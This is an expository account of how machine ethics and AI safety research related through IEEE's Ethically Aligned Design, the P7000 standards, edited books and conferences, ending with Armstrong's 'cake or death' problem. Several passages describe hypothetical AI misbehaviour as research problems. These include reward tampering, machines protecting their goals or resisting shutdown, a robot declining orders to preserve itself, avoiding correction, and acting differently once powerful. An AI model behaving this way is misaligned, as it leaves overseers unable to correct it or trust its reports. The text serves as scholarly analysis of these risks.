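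### Who sat on the two committees

Francesca Rossi co-chaired the 25-member committee on embedding values with AJung Moon, a Canadian doctoral student who had co-founded the Open Roboethics initiative, which polls the public about robots. The members included Wendell Wallach; the philosopher John Sullins, who also took part in the Hastings workshops; and Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who also co-chaired the committee on general principles.

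The AGI committee had six members. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, co-chaired it. The others were Paul Christiano, Bart Selman, Roman Yampolskiy, and Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Bourgon was the only person on both lists. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, was also on the embedding committee, so at least two of its members came from AI safety. The AGI committee had no machine ethicist. The two fields met on the executive committee, where Rossi and Ron Arkin sat with Mallah, but that committee had about 14 members and was responsible for the whole initiative.

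The four co-chairs of the Hastings project joined four different committees. Wallach worked on embedding values, Selman on AGI, Gary Marchant on law and Stuart Russell on autonomous weapons. Shannon Vallor joined a fifth, on design methods. As a result, neither of the two people who had set out the dispute about value alignment for the Hastings report helped to write the chapters that dealt with it. Spreading experienced people across the committees makes sense if the aim is eight good chapters, but it did nothing for the connection between machine ethics and AI safety that the Hastings organisers had been trying to make.

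### Following the norms of a community

The embedding committee conceded that nobody knew how to give a machine a computational structure that corresponds to a value such as respect. It thought norms were more manageable because a norm, such as "knock before entering a resident's room", is an instruction to act in a defined way in a defined context. A community's norms as a whole tend to reflect its values, so a machine that follows all of them will reflect those values too, even if no part of its software represents respect.

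Designers would identify the norms of the community the machine will join, build those norms into the machine, and then test whether people and machine are compatible. The committee thought a universal list of norms was unrealistic. Even within one community, a self-driving car and a care robot need different norms. Most social norms are unwritten, so they have to be inferred from behaviour, language and customs.

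Norms also conflict, which the committee called "moral overload". It recommended giving priority to the values shared by the larger groups of people affected, even against the wishes of the designer, manufacturer or client, and recording the reason for the choice. For example, if 60 of a care home's 100 residents wanted a robot to tell families about missed pills and 40 wanted it to keep quiet, the designers would have it tell the families, and they would record why.

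The committee also recommended special attention to vulnerable people. If the 40 are mostly residents whose relatives control their money, they have the most to lose, and the two recommendations conflict. The committee asked designers to be open about such conflicts, but openness does not resolve them. The robot could ask each resident, since the committee suggested questioning users directly, but that would not help with norms that apply to everyone at once, such as how much noise the robot may make at night.

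It is also not always clear which community counts. The committee referred readers to an Open Roboethics poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot.

The committee had much less to offer on how to build norms into software. It described top-down and bottom-up methods, compared bottom-up learning to the way a child slowly learns what is acceptable, and recommended encouraging research.

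Ethically Aligned Design was more original about testing. It held that a machine's norms should be compatible with people's norms but need not be identical. People don't expect a robot without emotions to follow the rules about showing them, but they may expect it to destroy itself to prevent harm to a human, which they would not demand of a colleague. The committee wanted tests of trust and approval before a machine went into wide use and throughout its working life, starting in special zones where people from the community could try it safely.

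People could also trust machines too much. The committee cited evidence that people follow even strange requests from robots, and it did not think a written disclaimer would protect them. It wanted machines to show continuously how confident they were, and not to operate outside conditions known to be safe.

### Designing capable systems to be safe

Bourgon and Mallah's committee started from safety researchers' usual worry that mistakes in a system's objective become more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. It drew examples of what can go wrong from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. One is a system that tampers with its own reward, like a care robot that falsifies its dose record. Such a robot might also behave well in the home where it trained but badly in one with a different layout or different patients. Or it might skip a dose to find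 out what happens, a kind of trial and error that is reasonable for learning a video game but could harm a patient.

The committee also repeated Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about self-protection and the pursuit of resources, and therefore asked research teams to make their systems "corrigible". The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI and others. A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down or modify it, and helps them do so if it is difficult.

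The most distinctive recommendation was to think about safety early, because adding it later may be hard. The committee compared AI to the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Its designers chose this to save memory and for elegance. But a careless program that copies text until it reaches the end marker can run past the space set aside for it and overwrite other data, which attackers have exploited for decades. If C had stored the length first, programs could have checked that the text would fit before copying it.

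This is a good example of a small early choice with lasting drawbacks, though such choices are easier to spot afterwards. The committee's rule of thumb was that rational, understandable systems would be easier to align than ones produced by brute trial and error, and it expected real systems to fall somewhere between the two. Developers have since built the most capable systems largely by gradient descent, which makes many small automatic adjustments and is closer to trial and error.

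The committee wanted systems that were "safe by design", meaning that the other precautions would prove unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators, held back only by limits on what it can do, is not safe by design. Containment, tripwires and monitoring are worth having as a backup.

It also recommended review boards of impartial experts, who would follow a project from the start. Researchers would agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system that far outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly or resists correction. The committee thought that AI developers should share safety results freely, and that staff should be able to tell the wider research community about poor safety practices without fear of retribution. It was less sure that openness was wise for other results.

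### What the two chapters had in common

The committees asked some of the same questions and gave different answers, as the table shows for version 1.

| | Embedding values | Safety of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A machine breaks local norms or disadvantages some groups | A capable machine pursues a badly specified objective |
| Whose wishes guide it | The community in which it works | Its operators, and ultimately all humanity |
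| Who needs to understand it | Users, regulators and accident investigators | Developers and operators |
| Where to test it | In zones where people can use it safely | In secure environments that can contain it |
| Outside check | A third party confirms a minimum level of value alignment | A review board follows the project |
| "Common good principle" | A way to settle conflicts between groups' priorities | Superintelligence should serve all humanity and widely shared ideals |

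The last row shows how little the two committees coordinated. Both recommended a "common good principle" but meant different things by it. The embedding committee took its version from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University. The AGI committee took its version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and FLI adopted almost the same wording at Asilomar the following month.

The embedding committee listed machine ethics, value alignment, safe AI and friendly AI as names for a single emerging field. Its suggested reading on how to build ethical machines came entirely from machine ethics and robot ethics, including books by Wallach and Allen and by the Andersons. The AGI committee cited Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and the Berkeley paper on CIRL. The embedding committee did not mention the CIRL paper, which works out in detail the bottom-up learning that the committee had only sketched.

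Part of the explanation is that people cite what they know, and both committees cited their own members. Wallach and Winfield appear in one set of references, and Christiano and Yampolskiy in the other. But Bourgon knew both chapters and could have added a cross-reference in one sentence. IEEE did not publish who drafted what, so he may have done little work on the embedding chapter, or he may have seen the two subjects as separate.

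This mattered because each committee had raised a problem that the other could have helped with. For example, the embedding committee treated the expectation that a machine should destroy itself to save a human as one of many norms that designers would find by asking people and then build in. But according to the argument that the AGI committee cited, a capable machine will protect itself by default. A designer who read only the chapter on norms would not learn that this norm may be unusually hard to keep in place.

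The AGI committee's advice also had a gap. Suppose the owner of a care home orders its robot to stop reporting residents' falls because the reports are bad for business. A corrigible robot would accept the modification and might even help with it, whereas a robot built on the embedding committee's advice would give the residents' priorities more weight than the owner's. The AGI committee recognized that operators might be bad people and asked for designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team", but it did not explain how to combine this with corrigibility.

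A designer could let operators shut a robot down but not change certain duties, or could leave the problem to inspectors and the courts. Either way, somebody has to decide which instructions a machine should refuse, and machine ethicists had been thinking about that for a decade. Safety researchers could have replied that if one of the fixed duties turned out to be wrong, operators could not correct it.

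Transparency was the most natural subject for joint work, because both committees' aims required explanations that match a system's real computation. The embedding committee wanted a robot to tell people what it was about to do and why. It preferred logic-based programs to machine learning because their behaviour corresponds more closely to what happens inside them. Its example was Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the result of each action a robot could take before the robot chooses, so an inspector can check which results it compared. The AGI committee wanted developers to understand a system well enough to be sure that it would stay safe even after its abilities grew quickly.

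### Why the 2019 edition has no AGI chapter

Version 2 still had a chapter on AGI. According to an outline by the website Explore AI Ethics (2017), the wording of the chapter's opening issue was nearly unchanged, but it now described a system's capability only in terms of how autonomously the system works across different domains. It no longer mentioned optimising "more complex objective functions", which is the kind of language safety researchers use.

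The First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, left out the chapter on AGI, along with those on autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality). The initiative said it could not include the three chapters "for timing reasons", and that they might appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once they had passed review and IEEE had accepted them. The edition has 11 chapters, and the one on embedding values had grown from 14 pages to 29.

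The official explanation is plausible, and there is no good evidence against it, though IEEE could be suspected of dropping weapons and superintelligence because they were controversial. Engineers were most likely to disagree about those two subjects, and disagreement can slow a review. But the chapter on virtual reality, which is not very controversial, was late too. Bourgon and Mallah were still listed as chairs of the AGI committee, and Mallah was still on the executive committee.

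The omission came at a bad time for the safety researchers. IEEE had hoped that version 2 would help bring about national and global policies in line with its principles. In March 2018 its standards arm, IEEE-SA (2018), announced plans to use the initiative's material and experts to address ethical issues in regulations, policies, standards and treaties. Officials who consulted the 2019 edition would find a full chapter on the norms of communities but nothing comparable on corrigibility, safe design or review boards for advanced AI.

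The eight general principles at the front do not mention AGI either. They cover human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, misuse and competence. The accountability principle is that systems should provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". This goes further than the Asilomar principles, which required an explanation only for judicial decisions, and it is close to Vallor's demand that machines be able to give reasons. It is also very hard to satisfy, because a learned network may have no rationale that a person would recognise.

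The 2019 text is a little more cautious in another respect. In 2016 the embedding committee wrote about machines entering human communities as "autonomous agents", which the 2019 text changes to "quasi-autonomous agents".

### From recommendations to the P7000 standards

The initiative also proposed technical standards. These matter more than recommendations because buyers can write them into contracts and regulators can refer to them. Three standards projects were under way when version 1 came out. By the end of 2017 there were 11, numbered P7000 to P7010, where the P marks a standard still in preparation.

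P7000, the first project, set out a process for finding and dealing with ethical problems from the start of a design. It applies to the people designing a system and does not require the system itself to reason morally. Several others, on privacy, bias, and the data of children and employees, also concern what organisations do. Four dealt more directly with the questions that divided machine ethicists and safety researchers.

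**P7001, on transparency**, was for systems that can assess their own actions and help users understand why they made a decision. It suggested fitting self-driving cars with an event recorder like the one in an aircraft, which the embedding committee had already proposed. IEEE later published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021. A recorder helps investigators after a crash, but it is less help with the AGI committee's problem of predicting what a system will do in conditions it has never encountered.

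**P7007, on ontologies**, is the closest to machine ethics, and IEEE published it as IEEE 7007-2021. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in an area and how they are related. For a care robot, it might specify that a patient is a person, that an instruction comes from someone, and that one party owes a duty to another. Two teams writing rules for their robots could then mean the same thing by "duty". The vocabulary does not solve the grounding problem that Daniel Weld had raised.

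**P7009, on fail-safe design**, is the closest of the 11 projects to AI safety. It was to include procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. This overlaps with the AGI committee's request for systems that "fail gracefully" when they meet unexpected inputs. But the committee had also insisted that fail-safe mechanisms are a backup for a system that is safe by design, and none of the projects was about safety by design, corrigibility or learning objectives from people.

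**P7010, on well-being**, is the project that most needed a safety researcher. IEEE planned to define measures of human well-being and the kinds of data that systems should be programmed to include to increase it. Such measures do little harm when people use them to judge a product, but a machine that tries to raise them faces the problem of a badly specified goal. A companion robot that aims to improve its owner's daily mood rating might learn to ask for the rating just after dinner, or to discourage him from phoning a sister who lowers his mood. The AGI committee had cited a paper on this kind of fault.

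Russell's worry that machines would change people's preferences also had a counterpart in the IEEE project P7008, which dealt with "nudges". IEEE defined these as open or hidden suggestions that a system uses to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The project was meant to describe typical nudges and establish ethical methods for designing systems that use them.

IEEE's overview of the projects does not name the members of the working groups, so it is unclear whether anyone from MIRI, FLI or Berkeley took part. By 2019 the initiative had other offshoots, including a certification programme for autonomous systems and a consortium of universities. Either could in principle have trained people in both machine ethics and AI safety, whereas Ethically Aligned Design covered them in separate chapters.

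## Conferences and edited books that brought both groups together

Machine ethicists and AI safety researchers also took part in the same academic conferences and edited books. Contributors signed their own papers, unlike the committees behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, so readers can see who replied to whom. Some ethicists replied to the safety researchers, but the reference lists suggest that the two groups read little of each other's work.

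### Müller's book on the risks of AI

The philosopher Vincent Müller, who ran a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, published papers from a conference called AGI-Impacts in a 2014 journal issue. Müller (2016) describes AGI-Impacts as the first conference on the subject. Readers downloaded the papers about 20,000 times from the journal's site in a year, so the publishers suggested turning the issue into a book. The book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, has 11 chapters after Müller's editorial.

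Three of the chapters are about giving machines morality as one possible way to make AGI safe. The people who had started the field of machine ethics (Allen, Wallach, Moor, the Andersons, Arkin and Bringsjord) did not write any of them.

In one of the three, Potapov and Rodionov proposed that a machine should learn values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing rewards. This resembles the bottom-up approach and has the same problem of how to choose the teachers.

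András Kornai relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Because the only basis for this claim is being an agent, they must grant the same right to every other agent. Kornai concluded that a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will necessarily come to understand what is moral. He was therefore rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But a machine could follow the argument and still not care about its conclusion. The argument also might not apply to a machine like Omohundro's chess robot, which needs electricity to win games but would have to think of electricity as a right, not just as useful.

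The remaining chapter is a critique of machine ethics by Miles Brundage, which first appeared in the journal issue. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, identified several inherent limitations of the approach, and Müller described them as deeply rooted in the nature of ethics itself. Three of the problems come up again in Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, who cite Brundage for them:

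- Nobody can compute all the effects of an action in a complex social situation, so even a flawless moral reasoner with perfect information may choose badly.
- Developers may supply faulty principles or training cases, from which the machine will infer faulty rules. The Andersons' reminder system learned its principle from four cases, so a mistake in one of them could have affected its answers to the others.
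- Some dilemmas may have no right answer for a machine to find.

Cave and colleagues also cite Allen for the first problem and the Andersons for the third. Machine ethicists already knew of these difficulties but thought partial progress was worthwhile, since a care robot can be useful without solving every dilemma. Brundage's points are more damaging if the machine is a superintelligence, because its mistakes could be much larger and harder to reverse.

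Müller saw "a divide opening up" between people concerned with "normal ethics" and those concerned with existential risk. His example of the first group was Mark Bishop, who argued in the book that machines would always lack consciousness and understanding, and that military uses of AI were a more sensible worry. Müller complained that Bostrom had dismissed consciousness and intentionality, the traditional subjects of the philosophy of AI, in a footnote. He thought both sides could be wrong and should talk to each other. Bishop's doubts about whether machines can think differ from the machine ethicists' disagreement with safety researchers. Wallach and Allen were trying to build better machines, and Moor had said that a machine could do ethics without being conscious.

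### The New York University conference of October 2016

The philosophers Ned Block, David Chalmers and S. Matthew Liao organised a two-day conference in New York in October 2016, according to NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It took place two weeks before the second Hastings workshop and had several of the same guests, including Wallach, Rossi, Russell, Yann LeCun and Daniel Kahneman. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did not take part in the Hastings project, also spoke.

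The programme from NYU (2016) lists 18 talks in five sessions. In the opening session, Bostrom spoke about the politics of developing AGI, and Virginia Dignum, of Delft University of Technology, spoke about ways to model ethical reasoning in robots. The longest session, on AI and human values, had Russell and Yudkowsky from AI safety, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark from FLI, Wallach from machine ethics, and the philosopher Steve Petersen.

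Wallach's talk was a direct reply to the safety researchers. He thought that engineers, as they began to build machines sensitive to human values, were making a concerted effort to replace the language of ethics with that of value alignment. He compared this to Enlightenment thinkers replacing the word "soul" with "self". He admitted that moral philosophers had failed in many ways and had never produced a clear procedure for making moral judgements, but he wanted people to consider what they would lose before they abandoned the language of ethics.

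Petersen also replied to the other side, arguing from Bostrom's own premises that a superintelligence was more likely to be ethical than Bostrom thought. Russell instead planned to answer critics who saw no need to reorient AI research towards provably beneficial systems. Yudkowsky was responding to the popular debate about who would control AGI, which he called moot unless somebody first solved the alignment problem. He expected alignment to be hard even if people had chosen an adequate task for the machine.

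These descriptions come from abstracts that the speakers wrote beforehand, so they do not show what anyone said in discussion. In the abstracts, only the ethicists responded to the other field.

Yudkowsky's claim also raises a disagreement about which work should come first. Lin had complained after Asilomar that people talked about aligning AI with human values without asking what those values were. Yudkowsky would answer that the choice of values makes no difference until someone can make a machine reliably pursue any chosen goal. This is a good reason to work on the technical problem, but it assumes that engineers can solve it first and choose the values afterwards.

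Peter Railton, the Michigan moral philosopher who later attended FLI's 2019 conference, had doubted this separation the day before. He thought people should ask how to build robots that can learn ethics, instead of how to build ethics into robots. Infants seem to pick up language and an understanding of cause and effect through general learning, without a built-in module for each. Railton thought moral learning could work in a similar way, and that empathy was crucial because it lets the learner simulate how an action would turn out for others.

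This is close to Russell's idea that machines should learn from people, but the robots would learn different things. If a patient refuses her medication, Russell's robot tries to work out what she wants. Railton's robot also tries to evaluate the situation from a point of view that isn't only its own or hers. Railton asked what prior assumptions and experience such a learner would need. Owain Evans's project had faced a similar question about learning preferences. The conference organisers put Railton in a session with Rossi and the software designer Stephen Wolfram, on a different day from Russell.

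### The Oxford volume of 2020

Liao edited the book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Oxford University Press published online in October 2020. Much of the material in its 17 essays came from the conference four years earlier. Symons (2025), in *Review Essay*, singled out two chapters as responses to arguments from Bostrom and others about superintelligence. Wallach and Vallor, who had developed their case against value alignment, wrote one, and Petersen wrote the other.

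Symons found a different split in the book. Many contributors denied that moral philosophy was directly useful for developing AI, or avoided the question. Some thought philosophers' disagreements were intractable, or that people would opt out of a system whose principles they disliked. Others said they were not trying to judge what should be done. The passages he quoted all come from the first 130 pages, and the book opens with a part on building ethics into machines. So Wallach and Vallor disagreed with some of the other people who wanted ethical machines, as well as with safety researchers.

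In his chapter, Railton argues that a machine should learn morality as children do, by watching how people in a community act and respond to one another. Symons objected that someone has to choose the community. A machine that learns from everything on the internet will learn racism too, so developers who select its training data are already making moral decisions. He added that mature people can criticise the norms they grew up with, while machine learning tends to produce agreement with the norms in its training data, so a machine would need teachers who can criticise their own community.

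This objection also counts against Yudkowsky's order of work. If a system learns its abilities from human writing, its developers cannot put off every question about values until they know how to control it. They could still put off the largest question, what goal to give a superintelligence.

In their chapter on public policy for superintelligence, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn discussed how to treat intelligent artificial beings fairly, whether such beings should have political representation, and who should control their ability to copy themselves. Symons suggested reading this as a philosophical fable, like the state of nature in early modern political philosophy, because questions about sharing wealth and governing complex systems arise anyway. The chapter shows that some safety researchers were interested in ethics, but here they focused on how people should treat machines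 and one another, while machine ethicists mainly wanted to know how a machine should make moral decisions.

Symons thought the book's most serious weakness was its part on the near future, which has essays on unemployment, autonomous weapons and sex robots but none on privacy, bias, fairness or explainability. Those had become the main subjects of AI ethics by the time he wrote, while a large part of the 500-page book covered the disagreement between machine ethicists and safety researchers.

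### The 2019 journal issue on machine ethics

*Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published a special issue called *Machine Ethics* in March 2019. Besides the editors' introduction, it has nine papers, including one by the Andersons on a care robot, one by Wallach and Marchant on governance, and one by Cave and colleagues on the risks of machine ethics itself. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who had helped write *Ethically Aligned Design*, was one of the four guest editors. No one from MIRI, FLI or Russell's group wrote for the issue.

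Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics*, their introduction to the issue, that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics. In one, Ron Arkin and two co-authors made a robot that sits in on a conversation between a patient and a health adviser. It can detect how loudly the patient speaks, whether he stands up to leave and whether the adviser asks him to take medicine. If the records show that he once reacted badly to the medicine, the robot warns the adviser.

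Another of the five was a robot that declines an instruction if it works out that obeying would harm itself. Winfield and his co-editors called it implicitly ethical, because it avoids bad outcomes only for itself. A safety researcher might see it as a small, harmless version of what Omohundro had warned about, since it puts its own preservation ahead of a human's order. This reasoning is sensible when it keeps a robot from walking off a table, but it would be dangerous if a much more capable machine applied it to an order to shut down. The editors did not discuss this risk.

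Critics had said that such robots only extend ordinary safety features. The editors replied with the example of a passer-by who stops a child from walking into a hole in the pavement. They argued that this act is moral because of the intention behind it, and that although a robot has no intentions, its designers do. By this argument a seat belt is ethical too, because its designers also meant well. The editors had a better answer in a comment by a philosopher, who accepted only that the robots can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", the consequences of an action.

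The editors also discussed how to test an ethical machine. The Andersons had shown a panel of five ethicists their system's decisions and asked whether they agreed. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across areas and was lowest on whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. But agreement with past decisions does not show how the machine reached them, so the editors preferred to verify its reasoning.

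Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield had worked on verification for several years. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of a robot's ordinary controller. The layer simulates what may happen next and steps in if another robot, standing in for a person, is at risk. Because the layer is separate, engineers can check it without analysing the rest of the software. The check covers only the situations the engineers have represented, and a robot in a real home will meet others.

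Omohundro had also asked for mathematical proofs of safety in his chapter of Müller's book, and Russell had made provably beneficial AI his aim. People in both fields therefore had similar ambitions for verification, but the introduction to the journal issue does not mention this.

Winfield and his co-editors thought that any machine that reasons about ethics would need especially strict oversight. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public would check its rules or training cases, then review every ethical decision it made during a probationary period. This is sensible for a care robot with a limited job. For a more capable system, good behaviour during probation would be weaker evidence of how it would behave later, because it might act differently once it had more power or worked in unfamiliar conditions.

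### Whether machines should reason about ethics at all

Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller wrote the paper that came closest to connecting the two fields' questions. They worked at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, and Weller had won one of FLI's 2015 grants. They distinguished between machines that are ethically aligned, meaning that their behaviour adequately protects the interests and values of the people concerned, and machines that can reason about ethics. In their account, machine ethicists pursue ethical reasoning as a way to achieve ethical alignment, which makes it possible to ask when such reasoning helps.

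Often a machine does not need to reason about ethics, as with Moor's cash machine. Even a complicated factory may need only one rule, to stop all the machines when a person comes in. Detecting the person may be hard, but the system then has no ethical question left to answer. Similarly, a program that estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin above a set level solves a hard factual problem but only a trivial ethical one.

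Cave and colleagues argued that moral reasoning becomes useful to a machine under what they called moral complexity. This arises when ethicists cannot state a general rule that settles every case and the machine may face too many different situations to list in advance. A care robot that must weigh a patient's health against her autonomy meets both conditions. So does a machine that must compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed emergency, if it will face situations its designers did not foresee.

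A program's reasons also matter more when its results are hard to judge. If a program only recommends cancer treatment, doctors can check whether fewer patients die or have unnecessary treatment. A program that manages all of a hospital's treatment decisions also has to decide which patients come first, and no single outcome shows whether it chose well. People would have to judge its reasons, which must reflect how it actually reached the decision. This was Vallor's argument about accountability, but it made clearer when the argument applies.

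Cave and colleagues then set out four risks:

- **Failure and corruption.** Everyone makes mistakes, but one program may repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose nurses wrongly overrule one refusal in 200, and their errors fall on different kinds of patient. A robot could have the same error rate because it treats everyone with slurred speech as confused. Patients with slurred speech would then never have their refusals respected. Hackers or malicious designers could also use a machine's skill at giving moral reasons to persuade people to accept something wrong.
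- **Imposing one set of values.** If some values cannot be compared, a machine has no correct answer to find when they conflict, but it still has to act. A nurse who settles such a case affects one ward, while a manufacturer's tie-breaking rule could affect every home that has the robot.
- **Creating machines that matter morally.** The abilities that let a machine reason about right and wrong might also give it rights, including a right not to be switched off.
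- **Weakening human responsibility.** Staff who leave moral decisions to a machine may never learn to make them, or may lose the skill. The machine is also most likely to ask for help in the hardest cases. Eventually people might not even recognise when it had failed.

The last two risks are about losing control of machines, which was the safety researchers' main subject. Omohundro described a robot that resists being switched off, whereas Cave and colleagues argued that people could lose control of one that does not resist, because they may decide they have no right to switch it off. Russell's off-switch game would not help here, since the robot already leaves the decision to the human.

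Three of the four risks that Cave and colleagues describe do not depend on moral reasoning, which weakens their case. A machine that only learns preferences can also repeat an error in every home, spread its makers' values and leave nurses out of practice. They admitted that avoiding moral reasoning would not prevent error or corruption. Their paper is therefore more useful as a list of problems for anyone who gives machines important decisions than as a reason to choose value alignment over machine ethics. They thought the potential benefits justified pursuing machine ethics if people could manage the risks.

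### Who cited whom

The reference lists of three texts give a rough measure of how much each field drew on the other.

| Text | References | Works from the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's editorial, on AI risk | 23 | None by Moor, Allen, Wallach or the Andersons |
| Cave and colleagues, on machine ethics | 75 | 1, Brundage's critique |
| Winfield and colleagues, on machine ethics | 55 | 1, a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI |

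Only two of the 153 references cross between the fields, and Brundage is the first author of both. Nine of Müller's references are by Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell and others who wrote about the long-term risks of AI. Cave and colleagues discuss a machine's right not to be switched off, but they cite Russell only for his AI textbook and do not cite Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Three reference lists are a small sample, and editors tend to cite their own contributors. Moor also helped edit the collection containing the Yudkowsky essay that Müller cites, and Winfield and his co-editors mention FLI's Asilomar principles. But introductions and surveys are meant to tell readers what else to read, and neither of the machine ethics papers cites the Berkeley group's work on preferences, nor does Müller's editorial cite Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*.

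Roman Yampolskiy's collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018) included a chapter by Rossi's team. This brought machine ethics research to readers who might otherwise have missed it, though contributing a chapter is not the same as doing joint research.

### From the AAAI workshops to AIES

Workshops at the large AI conferences were easier to get into than edited books. AAAI held one on AI and ethics in 2015. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), written for that workshop, discussed using formal methods to check a robot's ethical behaviour. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later applied the idea to the system in the 2019 journal issue.

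Another workshop was held on 9 July 2016, just before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York. The University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) credits FLI with extra funding that allowed some people to attend who otherwise could not have. FLI therefore helped pay for ethicists to meet AI researchers at an ordinary academic event as well as at its own conferences.

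AAAI's workshops led to a separate conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which Rossi helped found. It first met in New Orleans in February 2018, with 62 papers, two panels and four invited talks. Machine ethicists took part from the start. One paper re-examined Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, and another proposed a set of dilemmas for testing how machines make ethical decisions. Safety researchers, including Ryan Carey, also took part.

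Of these events, AIES is the best candidate for a shared institution, because people in either field could submit papers without an invitation. It was also open to researchers on fairness, privacy and the other social effects of AI that Symons found missing from Liao's book. Machine ethicists and safety researchers were therefore two groups among many at a conference that covered much more than their disagreement.

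Carey's paper on correcting machines and the paper by Rossi's team on ethical codes together raise the question of what a machine should do when a person's correction breaks the code, which neither field had answered. Carey and Rossi's team wrote separate papers, as did the contributors to Müller's and Liao's books.

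## Researchers who published across the two fields

Most contributors to the conferences and edited books kept to their own field's literature, but a few researchers used both fields' literature in the same paper. Several of them presented at AAAI's workshops on AI and ethics, where anyone could submit.

### Cake or death

The example that spread most widely between the fields came from AI safety. A version called *Cake, or death!*, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, was on a forum used by safety researchers by October 2012. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's centre in Oxford, set the example out formally in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015).

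A machine is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and it assigns the two equal probability. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmer which is right, without penalty, and it will accept the answer as true. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right and 0 otherwise, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right and 0 otherwise.

Armstrong described a machine that thinks it equally likely that it should bake a cake or kill three people, and that can ask which is right. Clearly it should ask, but he showed that a natural way of programming it leads it not to. By its present values, killing three people is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking a cake is worth 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up doing either, which is worth 1 on average by those values, so it kills without asking. The fault is that it uses its old values to judge what it will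 do after it has learned better ones. This is a small version of Omohundro's claim that a machine will protect its goals.

The obvious fix is to value each outcome by what the machine will believe when it gets there, but this can fail if the machine predicts the programmer's answer. Without a prediction, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the machine asks. If it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the machine's values change only when it hears the answer, so it avoids the conversation and kills three people. Armstrong compared this to "plausible deniability".

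His remedy was a rule that the machine's actions must not change, on average, the probability it assigns to each set of values being right. He strengthened the rule after finding a case that got around it, and noted that nobody knew how to build a general agent that satisfied it. As a fallback he described an "indifferent" machine, which neither resists nor seeks changes to its values, so it is safe to teach but has no incentive to learn.

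At AAAI's 2016 workshop, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, computer scientists at Brown University who worked on reinforcement learning, proposed another solution in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They treated ethical choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing everything about its situation and learns more from what it observes. Whether cake or death is right becomes a hidden fact about the world. The machine's goal is always to do what is right, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant of that fact.

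In this model, baking has a value of 0.5, killing has a value of 1.5, and asking first has a value of 2. A machine that can predict that the answer will be "cake" already believes that cake is right, so it values killing at 0 and starts baking.

In the second example from Abel and colleagues, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room. The long route avoids the fire but leaves a 5% chance that the object will burn. The reward is 6 for success and −10 for losing the object, so this route is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. The short route has a reward of 10 but a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The penalty for that is 5 if the owner cares more about the object and 20 if she cares more about the robot. Assuming the object survives even if the robot doesn't, the short route is worth 6.5 in the first case and −4 in the second. Asking her which she prefers carries a penalty of 0.5.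 If the two preferences are equally likely, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.2) ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 5.35, slightly more than taking the long route without asking. Abel and colleagues printed 5.7 for the long route, apparently because they left out the penalty for losing the object. With that figure, the robot should not ask when the preferences are equally likely, although they concluded that it should.

The right behaviour depends on small differences between numbers that a designer has to supply. Cake or death has the same weakness. If nobody is there to ask, the machine kills three people, because the example has no penalty for killing when killing is wrong. With a penalty of *L*, killing is worth 1.5 − 0.5*L*, so the machine prefers baking only if *L* is above 2, and the model includes no method for choosing *L*.

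Abel and colleagues thought their approach would also stop a robot from performing horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical, because the experiments would do too much harm. This is true only if the robot already suspects that the experiments are unethical. If it sees a 1% chance that an experiment does harm worth 20, the expected harm is 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 that the answer is worth in the cake or death problem.

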